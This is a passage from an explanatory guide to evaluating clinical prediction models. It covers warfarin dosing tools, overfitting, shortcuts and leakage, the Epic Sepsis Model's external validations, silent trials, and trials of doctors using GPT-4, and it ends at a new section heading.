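Fülöp and colleagues write that their NNTs, particularly the 3, compare favourably with those of statins. They give a range of 40 to 70 over five years for statins used to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Their NNT of 3 is for keeping one more patient's blood tests within limits during a hospital stay. The two numbers measure different outcomes over different periods, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

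The results from Petch and colleagues allow a fairer comparison with statins. If events occur at 4% a year, about 18.1% of patients have one within five years. A hazard ratio of 0.89 lowers that to 16.3%, giving a number needed to treat (NNT) of 55, within the statin range. But by the same calculation, the simple dosing rule would have an NNT of about 60. The statin figures are also based on randomised trials, whereas the warfarin figures assume that differences between clinics were caused by their dosing.

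### What a smaller dose error is worth

Most of the studies score a tool by how far its predicted dose is from the dose the patient eventually took. Fülöp and colleagues argue that reducing the mean absolute error from 1.3 mg to 0.9 mg a day "could prevent one dose adjustment for every three patients", but show no calculation. The effect of any error in milligrams depends on the patient's usual dose.

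Doctors typically change the dose in steps of 0.5 to 1 mg, so some reported improvements are too small to act on. One model in the review reduced the average error from 0.13 mg to 0.11 mg. The 0.11 mg figure is also doubtful, because the same model was wrong by more than 20% for about 27% of patients. If those patients needed 3 mg a day, their errors alone would make the average error across all patients at least 0.16 mg.

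A tool that perfectly reproduced the doctors' final doses would have an error of zero. It might help patients reach those doses sooner, but the error doesn't measure that. *AI‐assisted warfarin dose optimisation with CURATE.AI for clinical impact*, a retrospective study of 127 patients, found that its tool predicted doses more accurately than other published models. Still, the tool's estimated time in therapeutic range (TTR) was not significantly different from the physicians'.

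### Results outside the original data

A model's error may also be much larger in one group of patients than in another. Fülöp and colleagues describe a study by Choi and colleagues in which a model's average error was 1.0 mg in patients like those it was built on, compared with 1.3 mg for physicians. In an external validation, the error was 1.8 mg for both, so the model no longer had an advantage.

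Xue, He and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning guided prediction of warfarin blood levels for personalized medicine*, followed heart surgery patients prospectively. According to the review, the correlation between predicted and actual values fell from 0.978 to 0.595 in validation. Squaring these correlations shows that the share of variation between patients that the predictions accounted for fell from 96% to 35%.

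The reviewers also misread a difference between two R² values (the share of variation explained) as a loss of accuracy in predicting doses. They contrast 0.98 in a Chinese study of 413 patients with 0.56 in the multinational study by Petch and colleagues, and conclude that models of this type do not transfer well. The 0.98 measures how well a model predicted doses, but the 0.56 measures how closely clinics' agreement with a different type of model tracked their patients' TTR.

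Some models do keep their accuracy at other hospitals. In *Development of a system to support warfarin dose decisions*, a model built at one hospital predicted the next day's INR to within 0.3 for 84.0% of cases at two others, compared with 81.9% for ten expert physicians. Only 53.4% of its predictions for the eighth day were that close. Choosing a dose is more like predicting the eighth day's INR than the next day's, because warfarin takes several days to have its full effect.

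### Gene-guided dosing as a test of the idea

Large randomised trials have compared warfarin dosing with and without genetic information, which tests more directly whether better dose prediction helps patients. Variants of two genes, CYP2C9 and VKORC1, explain 40% to 50% of the variation in the doses people need, so an algorithm that includes them should predict a better starting dose.

In COAG, an American trial published in 2013, about 1,000 patients received starting doses from an algorithm that used either genetic and clinical information or clinical information alone. Over the first four weeks, average time in therapeutic range (TTR) was practically the same in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 3.4 percentage points worse with gene-guided dosing to 3.1 points better. TTR did not differ significantly even among patients for whom the two algorithms' doses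 differed by at least 1 mg a day. Most improvements in dose prediction reported in the machine-learning literature are smaller than that. Black patients spent less time in range when their doses were gene-guided.

EU-PACT, a European trial published the same year, had a better result. Average TTR over 12 weeks was 67.4% with gene-guided dosing and 60.3% with standard dosing. The comparison group started on a fixed schedule of doses, not a clinical algorithm, which made it easier for gene-guided dosing to show a benefit. *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing* later found a similar gain of 7.5 percentage points at three British clinics, compared with matched clinics that followed their normal practice.

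If the association between TTR and events in the study by Petch and colleagues is causal, a 7-point gain in TTR would prevent roughly one stroke, clot or major bleed a year for every 220 patients. EU-PACT had 455 patients and lasted three months, so it could not have detected a benefit of that size.

GIFT, published in 2017, came closer to measuring patient benefit. It included about 1,600 older people having a hip or knee replaced, and its combined outcome was a major bleed, a clot in a vein, an INR of 4 or more, or death. This outcome occurred in 10.8% of patients with gene-guided dosing and 14.7% with clinically guided dosing, an NNT of about 26. Most of the difference came from the INR results. There were 2 major bleeds with gene-guided dosing and 8 with clinically guided dosing, and 33 clots compared with 38, but neither difference was statistically significant. For major bleeds alone,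 the NNT is about 130, and the trial cannot rule out no benefit.

These trials show that a more accurate prediction can leave TTR unchanged when the comparison group is already dosed with a good algorithm. Dryden and colleagues cite meta-analyses of trials of gene-guided dosing that found inconsistent effects on TTR and bleeding, and no difference in deaths or clots. These results don't show that machine-learned doses would fail, because a gene test mainly improves the starting dose, which doctors soon correct using INR results, whereas some machine-learning tools keep adjusting the dose for months.

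### Prospective tests of machine-learned doses

Li and colleagues prospectively tested AI-WAR, a machine-learning tool, in 400 patients in Hunan, China. Half used the software, which reminded them to have INR tests, alerted their doctors and recommended doses. The other half had usual care. After the researchers matched similar patients from the two groups, median TTR was 81.3% with the software and 48.7% without it. Before matching, there were 27 adverse events among the 200 software users and 57 among the other 200. If each event happened to a different patient, the NNT is about 7.

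That would be an impressive NNT for an outcome patients care about, but the patients chose their own group, and those willing to learn new software may also be more careful about taking their tablets. The adverse event rates after matching are also unclear, because the published percentages, 9.6% and 19.7%, fit groups of 188 patients, not the 118 the study reports.

The dosing model probably explains only part of the improvement. Its doses were within 20% of the doctors' doses in 66.6% of cases, which Li and colleagues say is not much better than conventional models. Reminders and organised follow-up may have contributed more. One study in the review by Fülöp and colleagues found an average TTR of 79.9% at a traditional hospital anticoagulation clinic, nearly the same as the 80.6% at an internet clinic that used machine learning. Li and colleagues also built an improved model that matched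 80.3% of doses, but they tested it on data they had already collected, so no patient took a dose it recommended.

*Personalised Warfarin Dosing in Children Post-cardiac Surgery* reports a small study in which doctors overrode 22 of 571 doses recommended by a computer model. The 26 children already established on warfarin spent 85.5% of the time in therapeutic range when the model set the doses and 80.2% when doctors did, but the difference was not significant. It became significant after the researchers excluded five children whose treatment had been interrupted. Four of the five interruptions happened while the model was setting doses, so excluding these children favoured the model.

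A randomised trial would separate the effect of the doses from the effect of who chooses to use the software. The University of Louisville planned such a trial, *Reinforcement Learning for Warfarin Dosing*, which would have assigned 160 patients to doses from either a reinforcement-learning model or an expert and followed them for six months. The university registered the trial in 2019 but withdrew it before enrolling anyone because the expected funding did not arrive. The main outcome was the percentage of INR results in range, so even a clear success would have left the effect on bleeding uncertain.

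Fülöp and colleagues call for a trial large enough to detect a fall in major bleeding from 2% to 1.5% a year, and put the number needed at 3,500 patients per group. A one-year trial with 80% power would need about 10,800 per group by the standard formula. Their figure would be about right if the trial followed everyone for three years.

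## Testing whether accuracy survives in new hospitals and patients

Several of the warfarin models lost accuracy in patients unlike those their developers had studied, and this happens throughout medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites an external validation of 104 models that predict heart and circulatory disease. External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place, time or population that its developers did not use. The median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' own data and 0.64 in the new patients. About a third of the drop arose because the new patients were more alike than the original ones, which made them harder to rank by risk.

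### Overfitting and overused test sets

A model overfits when it learns chance features of its training data along with the real patterns. Developers try to detect this by setting some patients aside as a test set. This works less well if they keep adjusting the model and checking its score on the same test set, because some adjustments raise the score only by luck. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) cites a demonstration in which such adjustments produced better-than-chance scores on random data.

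Online contests show the effect because entrants see their scores on a public test set, but the organisers rank them on a private one. Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical imaging contests. In five, the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the typical change in an algorithm's score between the two test sets. In a sixth, scores fell on the private set by more than the winner's lead. A hospital that chose the winner of any of these six might do no better than with an algorithm ranked well below it.

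An individual model's accuracy can fall much further. *Exploring novel algorithms for atrial fibrillation detection by driving graduate level education* describes a contest to detect an irregular heart rhythm. The contest scored models with F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV) and equals 1 for a perfect tool. One model scored 0.993 on a public test set and 0.554 on a hidden one. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* describes a lung cancer contest in which an entrant used the five-digit leaderboard scores to work out the correct answer for all 198 patients in the public test set. Several others copied the method and got perfect scores.

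Researchers who publish on the same few datasets run a similar risk, even without cheating. Van de Putte and Speeckaert (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis*, describe a neural network that detected chronic kidney disease with 100% accuracy on a public dataset of 400 patients. They advise caution because the dataset is small and heavily reused. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) found that researchers claimed their new method beat earlier ones in more than 80% of a sample of imaging papers. In 86% of the papers on classification, this claim had a more than 5% chance of being false.

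### Shortcuts

A model can also learn a pattern that holds in its own data but is useless elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

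Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no other information, would give an AUC of 0.861. The networks could do this because they identified the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

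To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model's score on its own test set rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

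Early in the pandemic, many teams trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built models the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The models lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals, partly because the small letter that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side looked different in the two sources. Swapping these letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays changed the models' predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

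DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss a shortcut. In both of their datasets, infected patients were positioned differently in front of the X-ray machine from other patients, so a model that relied on position could score well in both. Researchers can look for such shortcuts by comparing patients who share the suspicious feature. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the request, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

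### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often recognise late. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model, using records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert. The researchers counted patients as having sepsis if they met a definition based on national surveillance criteria, or if they had a relevant diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and a failing organ within six hours of each other.

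| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model had an AUC of 0.63 and was poorly calibrated. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. It flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time. These are the patients an alert might have helped, one for every 38 alerts.

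The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also timed the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh thought this definition was not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

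Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports published AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

### Leakage

The 0.47 comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a study by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues at the same Michigan hospital. They suspected leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs contain the answer or clues that would not be available when staff need the prediction. The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors prescribe when they already suspect an infection. They therefore scored the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays, each time using only predictions made before a different cutoff.

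| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had acted before the patient met the criteria. The model was slightly worse than guessing on the predictions that could have given them new information. The earlier cut-off also leaves the model with fewer test results, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

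The timing of alerts can also change how accurate a model appears. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Sepsis occurred in 31% of the visits with an alert, but when the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, the PPV was 7.6% and the sensitivity 14.7%. The alerts gave a median warning time of zero minutes.

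Leakage affects images too. Varoquaux and Cheplygina point out that some X-rays used to train detectors of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, which is the treatment for a collapsed lung. A model that learns to spot drains will do well on those X-rays but fail on undiagnosed patients. Developers can also cause leakage by putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets, because the model may then recognise the patient instead of the disease.

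### Who counts as a case

No single test proves that a patient has sepsis, so a model's measured accuracy depends on the definition researchers choose. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of the second version of Epic's model, which ran on live patients without showing its output to staff. The trial covered 198,494 visits and admissions to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. For the same patients and predictions, the AUC was 0.94 with the definition used for American hospital quality reports, 0.89 with the one most common in research and 0.85 with the one used for national surveillance.

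Many definitions also depend on what doctors did. The research definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If the model flags a case that every doctor misses, the alert counts as a false alarm. An alert may also count as correct because it prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who didn't need them.

Experts also often disagree about images. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. In *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images*, several standard neural networks did well on a public collection of children's X-rays. Their average F1 score fell by as much as 0.19 on X-rays from a hospital that combined laboratory, radiological and clinical evidence for each diagnosis. The two hospitals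 may have differed in other ways, so stricter diagnosis may not explain the whole drop.

### Easy patients

A test is easier if it includes many obviously healthy people. In Alzheimer's research, for example, telling patients from healthy volunteers is much less useful than predicting which people with early symptoms will get worse. Varoquaux and Cheplygina reviewed hundreds of brain-scan studies and found that the larger ones, which are closer to real practice, tended to report lower accuracy.

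The sepsis figures from Mass General Brigham show how large the effect can be. About two-thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis by the research definition. The AUC of 0.89 includes these patients. Among patients admitted to hospital, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a hospital that would use the tool on admitted patients.

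### Different hospitals, different years

In 2022, Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals tune on their own past records before using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 visits and admissions at four American health systems. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

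| Health system | AUC | Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital that copied its alert threshold from another could get a very different number of alerts. The last column shows the share of patients the researchers excluded because they developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. At Michigan, detecting 60% of the remaining cases would mean detecting only 42% of all cases.

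A model's accuracy varies between hospitals partly because their patients differ. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a study of the original model in more than 800,000 visits and admissions at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because other very sick patients resemble those with sepsis. The second version also did worse at the two specialist centres, Michigan and Oregon, than at the two systems that included community or safety-net hospitals.

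Staff also record things differently. In a study of ovarian tumours that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the share of patients recorded as taking hormone therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician examined them. Some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormone therapy. A model that uses this item would give the same woman different risks in different clinics.

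Patients and treatments change over time too. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated the risk in Britain and Ireland in 2001, predicting that 5.6% of patients would die when 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the growing overestimate.

The alert's workload can also change while its AUC stays the same. As calculated earlier, moving the invented alert to a hospital where only 1% of admissions deteriorate would cut its PPV to 7% and raise the number of alerts per deterioration prevented from 21 to 71. To meet the limit of 30 without missing more cases, the alert would need a specificity of 96.2% instead of 90%, cutting false alarms from 990 to 375 per 10,000 admissions. The new hospital could raise the alert threshold, but that would also remove some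 true alarms.

### Exam questions for language models

Developers have mostly tested medical language models on multiple-choice questions like those in licensing exams. On MedQA, a widely used set of these questions, Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% in December 2022, its successor scored 86.5% in May 2023, and the best models scored above 90% by 2025. Each question has one correct option and describes a patient in a paragraph that already contains the important findings. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply textbook medicine, but not that it would ask a patient the right questions to get those findings.

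The questions are available online, so they and their answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. In 2025, Suhana Bedi and colleagues at Stanford tested for a related weakness by replacing the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A model that could reason through a question should still have been able to rule out the wrong options. All six models scored lower on the altered questions, by about 9 to 38 percentage points. These questions may be harder for doctors too, so the drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

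Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble real use. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and uses criteria written by 262 doctors to mark a model's replies. OpenAI's o3 had the best score at the time, 60%. HealthBench is a broader test than an exam, but it still assesses the text of a reply, not what happens to a patient who reads it.

### How to run an external validation

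Researchers usually start with an internal validation, which tests the model on patients from the same population used to build it. They may set some patients aside or repeatedly rebuild the model on different samples. This detects overfitting but not problems that arise elsewhere. A temporal validation uses later patients from the same place, and a geographical one uses patients from another place. Accuracy can fall even within the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on its first set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended almost a year beyond the first.

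When judging sample size, the number of patients who have the event matters most. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 events. Dutta and colleagues instead used a method by Riley and colleagues, which bases the sample size on how precise the estimates need to be.

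One of the quantities to estimate is the ratio of observed to expected events, which is 1 if the model predicts the right number overall. The standard error of its logarithm is approximately:

- √((1 − event rate) / number of events)

With 100 events and a 4% event rate, the confidence interval around a ratio of 1 runs from about 0.83 to 1.21. The model could therefore overestimate or underestimate risk by about a fifth, and the error could go undetected. To narrow the interval to 0.9–1.1, the invented hospital would need about 370 events, or 9,200 admissions. The hospital with a 1% event rate would need about 38,000 admissions.

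**Calibration.** A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal, and a line below it means the model overestimates risk. Researchers also report the calibration slope, which is below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 65% of the number predicted, and the slope was 0.50. Doctors could not have treated its percentages as accurate, although its AUC was a reasonable 0.77.

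A good overall score can hide poor results for women, older patients or one type of ward, so researchers should report these groups separately and include enough cases in each. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in the Mass General Brigham trial, one patient had sepsis by the surveillance definition, and the AUC was 0.04, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.05. There was also one case by the research definition, and the AUC was 0.80. The narrow interval around 0.04 is misleading because resampling a single case cannot show how the model would rank a different one.

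A new model should be tested against whatever the hospital already uses, on the same patients. The four health systems could compare the two Epic models directly because the original kept running in the background while the second sent alerts. Simple methods are sometimes more accurate. Van de Putte and Speeckaert cite a study of kidney function in which 74.1% of the estimates from a standard formula were within 30% of the measured value, compared with 58.9% for a machine-learning model.

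Two checklists help readers judge the result. TRIPOD+AI lists what researchers should report about a prediction model. PROBAST+AI helps readers assess the risk of bias in four areas: the participants (e.g. easy patients), the predictors (e.g. leakage), the outcome (e.g. doctor-dependent definitions) and the analysis (e.g. overfitting). *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* used an earlier version of PROBAST to assess seven models that predict outcomes for dialysis patients with an infection of the abdominal lining. Five had a high risk of bias and two had an unclear risk, and nobody had tested any of the seven prospectively.

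A good rating means that a study's findings are believable, even if they show that the model performs badly.

### Why no model is validated for good

Researchers often call a model "validated" after one successful external test. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take the word as approval for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients, measurements and treatments differ between places and change over time. A single test shows only how the model performed in one place at one time. Van Calster and colleagues also object to journals requiring an external validation for every new model, because researchers may then report only a setting where the model did well.

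The COVID-19 model shows that an average result can be a poor guide to performance in the next hospital. Researchers used the model's results in 24 groups of patients to calculate the range to expect in a new group. The AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87, and the number of deaths could be from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

Taken literally, the argument could justify never using a model, since more testing is always possible. Van Calster and colleagues accept that consistent results from dozens of varied locations would be very reassuring, though not a guarantee. They advise validating a model locally before using it and considering whether to monitor it afterwards. A silent trial is a good way to do the local validation, because it tests the model on the hospital's own patients and data before anyone acts on the output.

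Local testing matters even more for models that each hospital tunes on its own records. Wong and colleagues could not say how the second version of Epic's model performs without tuning, because all four health systems had tuned it. In effect, they tested four related models, and a fifth hospital that tunes the software on its own patients will have a new, untested one.

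## Finding out what people do with the tool's output

Even after a hospital has tested a model on its own patients, the output helps nobody until someone acts on it. A correct alert doesn't change care if staff already knew about the problem, the alert comes too late, no useful treatment exists or staff ignore it. Wrong output can harm patients if staff follow it.

Earlier calculations assumed that staff prevent deterioration in one in five of the 300 patients the hypothetical alert flags correctly. The table shows one possible breakdown of what happens to all 300.

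| What happens after a correct flag | Patients |
|---|---|
| Staff were already treating the patient | 120 |
| The alert came too late for treatment to work | 45 |
| No treatment would have changed the outcome | 75 |
| The alert led to treatment that prevented deterioration | 60 |

Real proportions can be less favourable. In 85% of sepsis cases in the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, staff had acted before the patient met the criteria.

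A model can also make a doctor more certain without changing what the doctor does. Ehrmann and colleagues propose measuring how much uncertainty a model removes, using entropy, which is the sum of −p × log₂ p over the possible diagnoses. If a doctor thinks four causes of a fever are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If the model then gives one cause a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy falls by about 1.15 bits, to 0.85.

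The measure is meant as an early filter, before anyone calculates net benefit, and Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge its limits. A model can score well by being confidently wrong, or score badly and still be useful, for instance by raising doubts about a patient whom everyone thought was at low risk. And if the doctor would prescribe the same antibiotic for all four causes, removing 1.15 bits of uncertainty does not help the patient.

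### When staff act on half the alerts

Preventing 60 deteriorations also depends on staff responding to every alert. The table compares this case with the earlier one, in which staff respond to a random half of the alerts.

| Per 10,000 admissions | Staff act on every alert | Staff act on half |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 24% | 24% |
| Deteriorations prevented | 60 | 30 |
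| Alerts per deterioration prevented | 21 | 42 |
| Admissions per deterioration prevented | 167 | 333 |

The tool now exceeds the hospital's limit of 30 alerts, although it flags the same patients as before. To stay within the limit, staff would have to act on at least 70% of alerts, which would prevent 42 deteriorations.

Staff spend little time on alerts they ignore, but they have to read each one before dismissing it, and 630 pointless interruptions make the next alert easier to ignore. If ignored alerts took no time, each deterioration prevented would take 14 hours of work, which is less than the 20 the hospital was willing to spend. But the hospital had also decided that preventing fewer than 42 deteriorations was not worthwhile.

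Staff are unlikely to choose at random which alerts to respond to, and their choices can increase or reduce the benefit to patients. If nurses were good at spotting false alarms, their 630 responses might include 250 of the 300 correct flags. They would then prevent about 50 deteriorations, or one for every 25 alerts. But nurses might respond mainly to alerts about patients they were already worried about. Those include the 120 whom staff were already treating, so the responses would go to the patients whom the alert helps least. A hospital therefore needs to know which alerts staff ignore as well as how many.

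### Running the tool silently

A hospital can run a silent trial before showing a tool's output to staff. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict whether a child's swollen kidney would need surgery or recover by itself. It had an AUC of 0.90 in the original data.

From August to December 2020, a research team ran the model on new patients, whose doctors did not see its predictions. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The new patients were younger, and the split between left and right affected kidneys was different, so the researchers added age and side to the model, which raised the AUC only to 0.51.

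The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.92. Testing the model on more of the old images would not have revealed the fault.

Running a tool silently can also expose a mistake in how developers chose their patients. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on connecting models to live hospital records, gives the example of excluding patients for reasons that nobody could know when the model makes its prediction. A developer might leave out everyone who went home within a day, but on a live ward the model has to score those patients too.

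A longer silent trial can show whether accuracy is stable. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a team at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a length-of-stay prediction model on 1,052 admissions and grouped the results by month for six months.

Most silent trials leave out what a hospital needs to know about how its staff would use the tool. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published between 2015 and 2025. The great majority reported AUC, predictive values and similar measures. Far fewer checked the output against what was clinically true of the patients at the time, and there was relatively little discussion of how people would use the tool. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

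The invented hospital should record when each alert would have appeared and what staff had done by then. Doctors could then read the notes of the 300 correctly flagged patients and count those who were not yet receiving treatment and might have benefited from it. If there are fewer than 42, the hospital should stop, because the alert could not meet the limit of 30 even if staff answered every alert and every treatment worked.

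The original Epic Sepsis Model would have failed this test in Michigan, where only one alert in 38 flagged a patient it might have helped.

The hospital should also stop, at least until it has fixed the problem, if data reach the model too late, if there are more alerts than staff could answer, or if the model misses far more cases in one group of patients than in others. Passing the silent trial justifies showing the output to a few staff, but the trial doesn't test whether they will use it, because nobody has seen it yet.

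### Trying it on a small scale

In an early live evaluation, a small number of clinicians use the tool while caring for real patients. DECIDE-AI is a checklist of what researchers should report from such a study. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, and it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. The items include the intended users, how the tool fits into existing care and how it might affect patients' outcomes.

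DECIDE-AI sets no pass marks, so the invented hospital has to choose its own. It might try the alert on a few wards until staff have received 200 alerts, recording how many they answer, why they dismiss the others, how long they take to respond and whether anyone is harmed. If staff answer 100 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval for the response rate is 43% to 57%. The interval should be somewhat wider because the same few nurses receive many of the alerts, but it would still be well below the required 70%. The hospital should then find out why staff dismiss alerts, and abandon the tool if changing its design or the staffing doesn't help. It should stop immediately if the alert is causing serious harm, such as by drawing staff away from sicker patients.

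The same 200 alerts would come from about 1,600 admitted patients, roughly 63 of whom would deteriorate without the alert. If staff acted on every alert, they would prevent about ten of these deteriorations, too few to distinguish from chance. A study of this size can therefore show that staff don't use a tool, but it can't show that patients benefit when staff do use it.

### Doctors using GPT-4

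Researchers can also test how people use a tool by giving them written cases. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases described real patients but had never been public, so they could not have been in a language model's training data. All the doctors could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus.

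The doctors had to list three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose the most likely one and propose next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), a difference that chance could easily explain.

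The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and it outscored the doctors who worked without it by 16 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). Most of this apparent advantage disappeared when doctors used the tool.

One likely reason is that the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the doctors had no training in using it. Nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used it at most once before. The scoring may also have favoured the model by giving marks for writing out evidence on both sides, which a language model does quickly and thoroughly. Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients by itself. Doctors had already examined the patients and summarised the important findings, and the test did not measure whether the model could have obtained them.

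The result also depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a similar trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage the patients in five written cases. According to the summary in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), and doctors who used it took about two minutes longer per case.

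Later models have replaced GPT-4, so these scores no longer measure what current AI can do. There is little newer evidence of the same kind. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched for studies up to August 2026, excluding preprints, and found no randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis other than the one by Goh and colleagues. In the trial of simulated primary care consultations described earlier, published the following month, AI assistance raised the share of correct diagnoses by 12.3 points. Doctors can therefore benefit from a language model's advice. But the two trials differed in their tools, cases and scoring, so they don't show whether the better result came from a better model or from a better way of presenting its advice.

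### Reading scans in a laboratory

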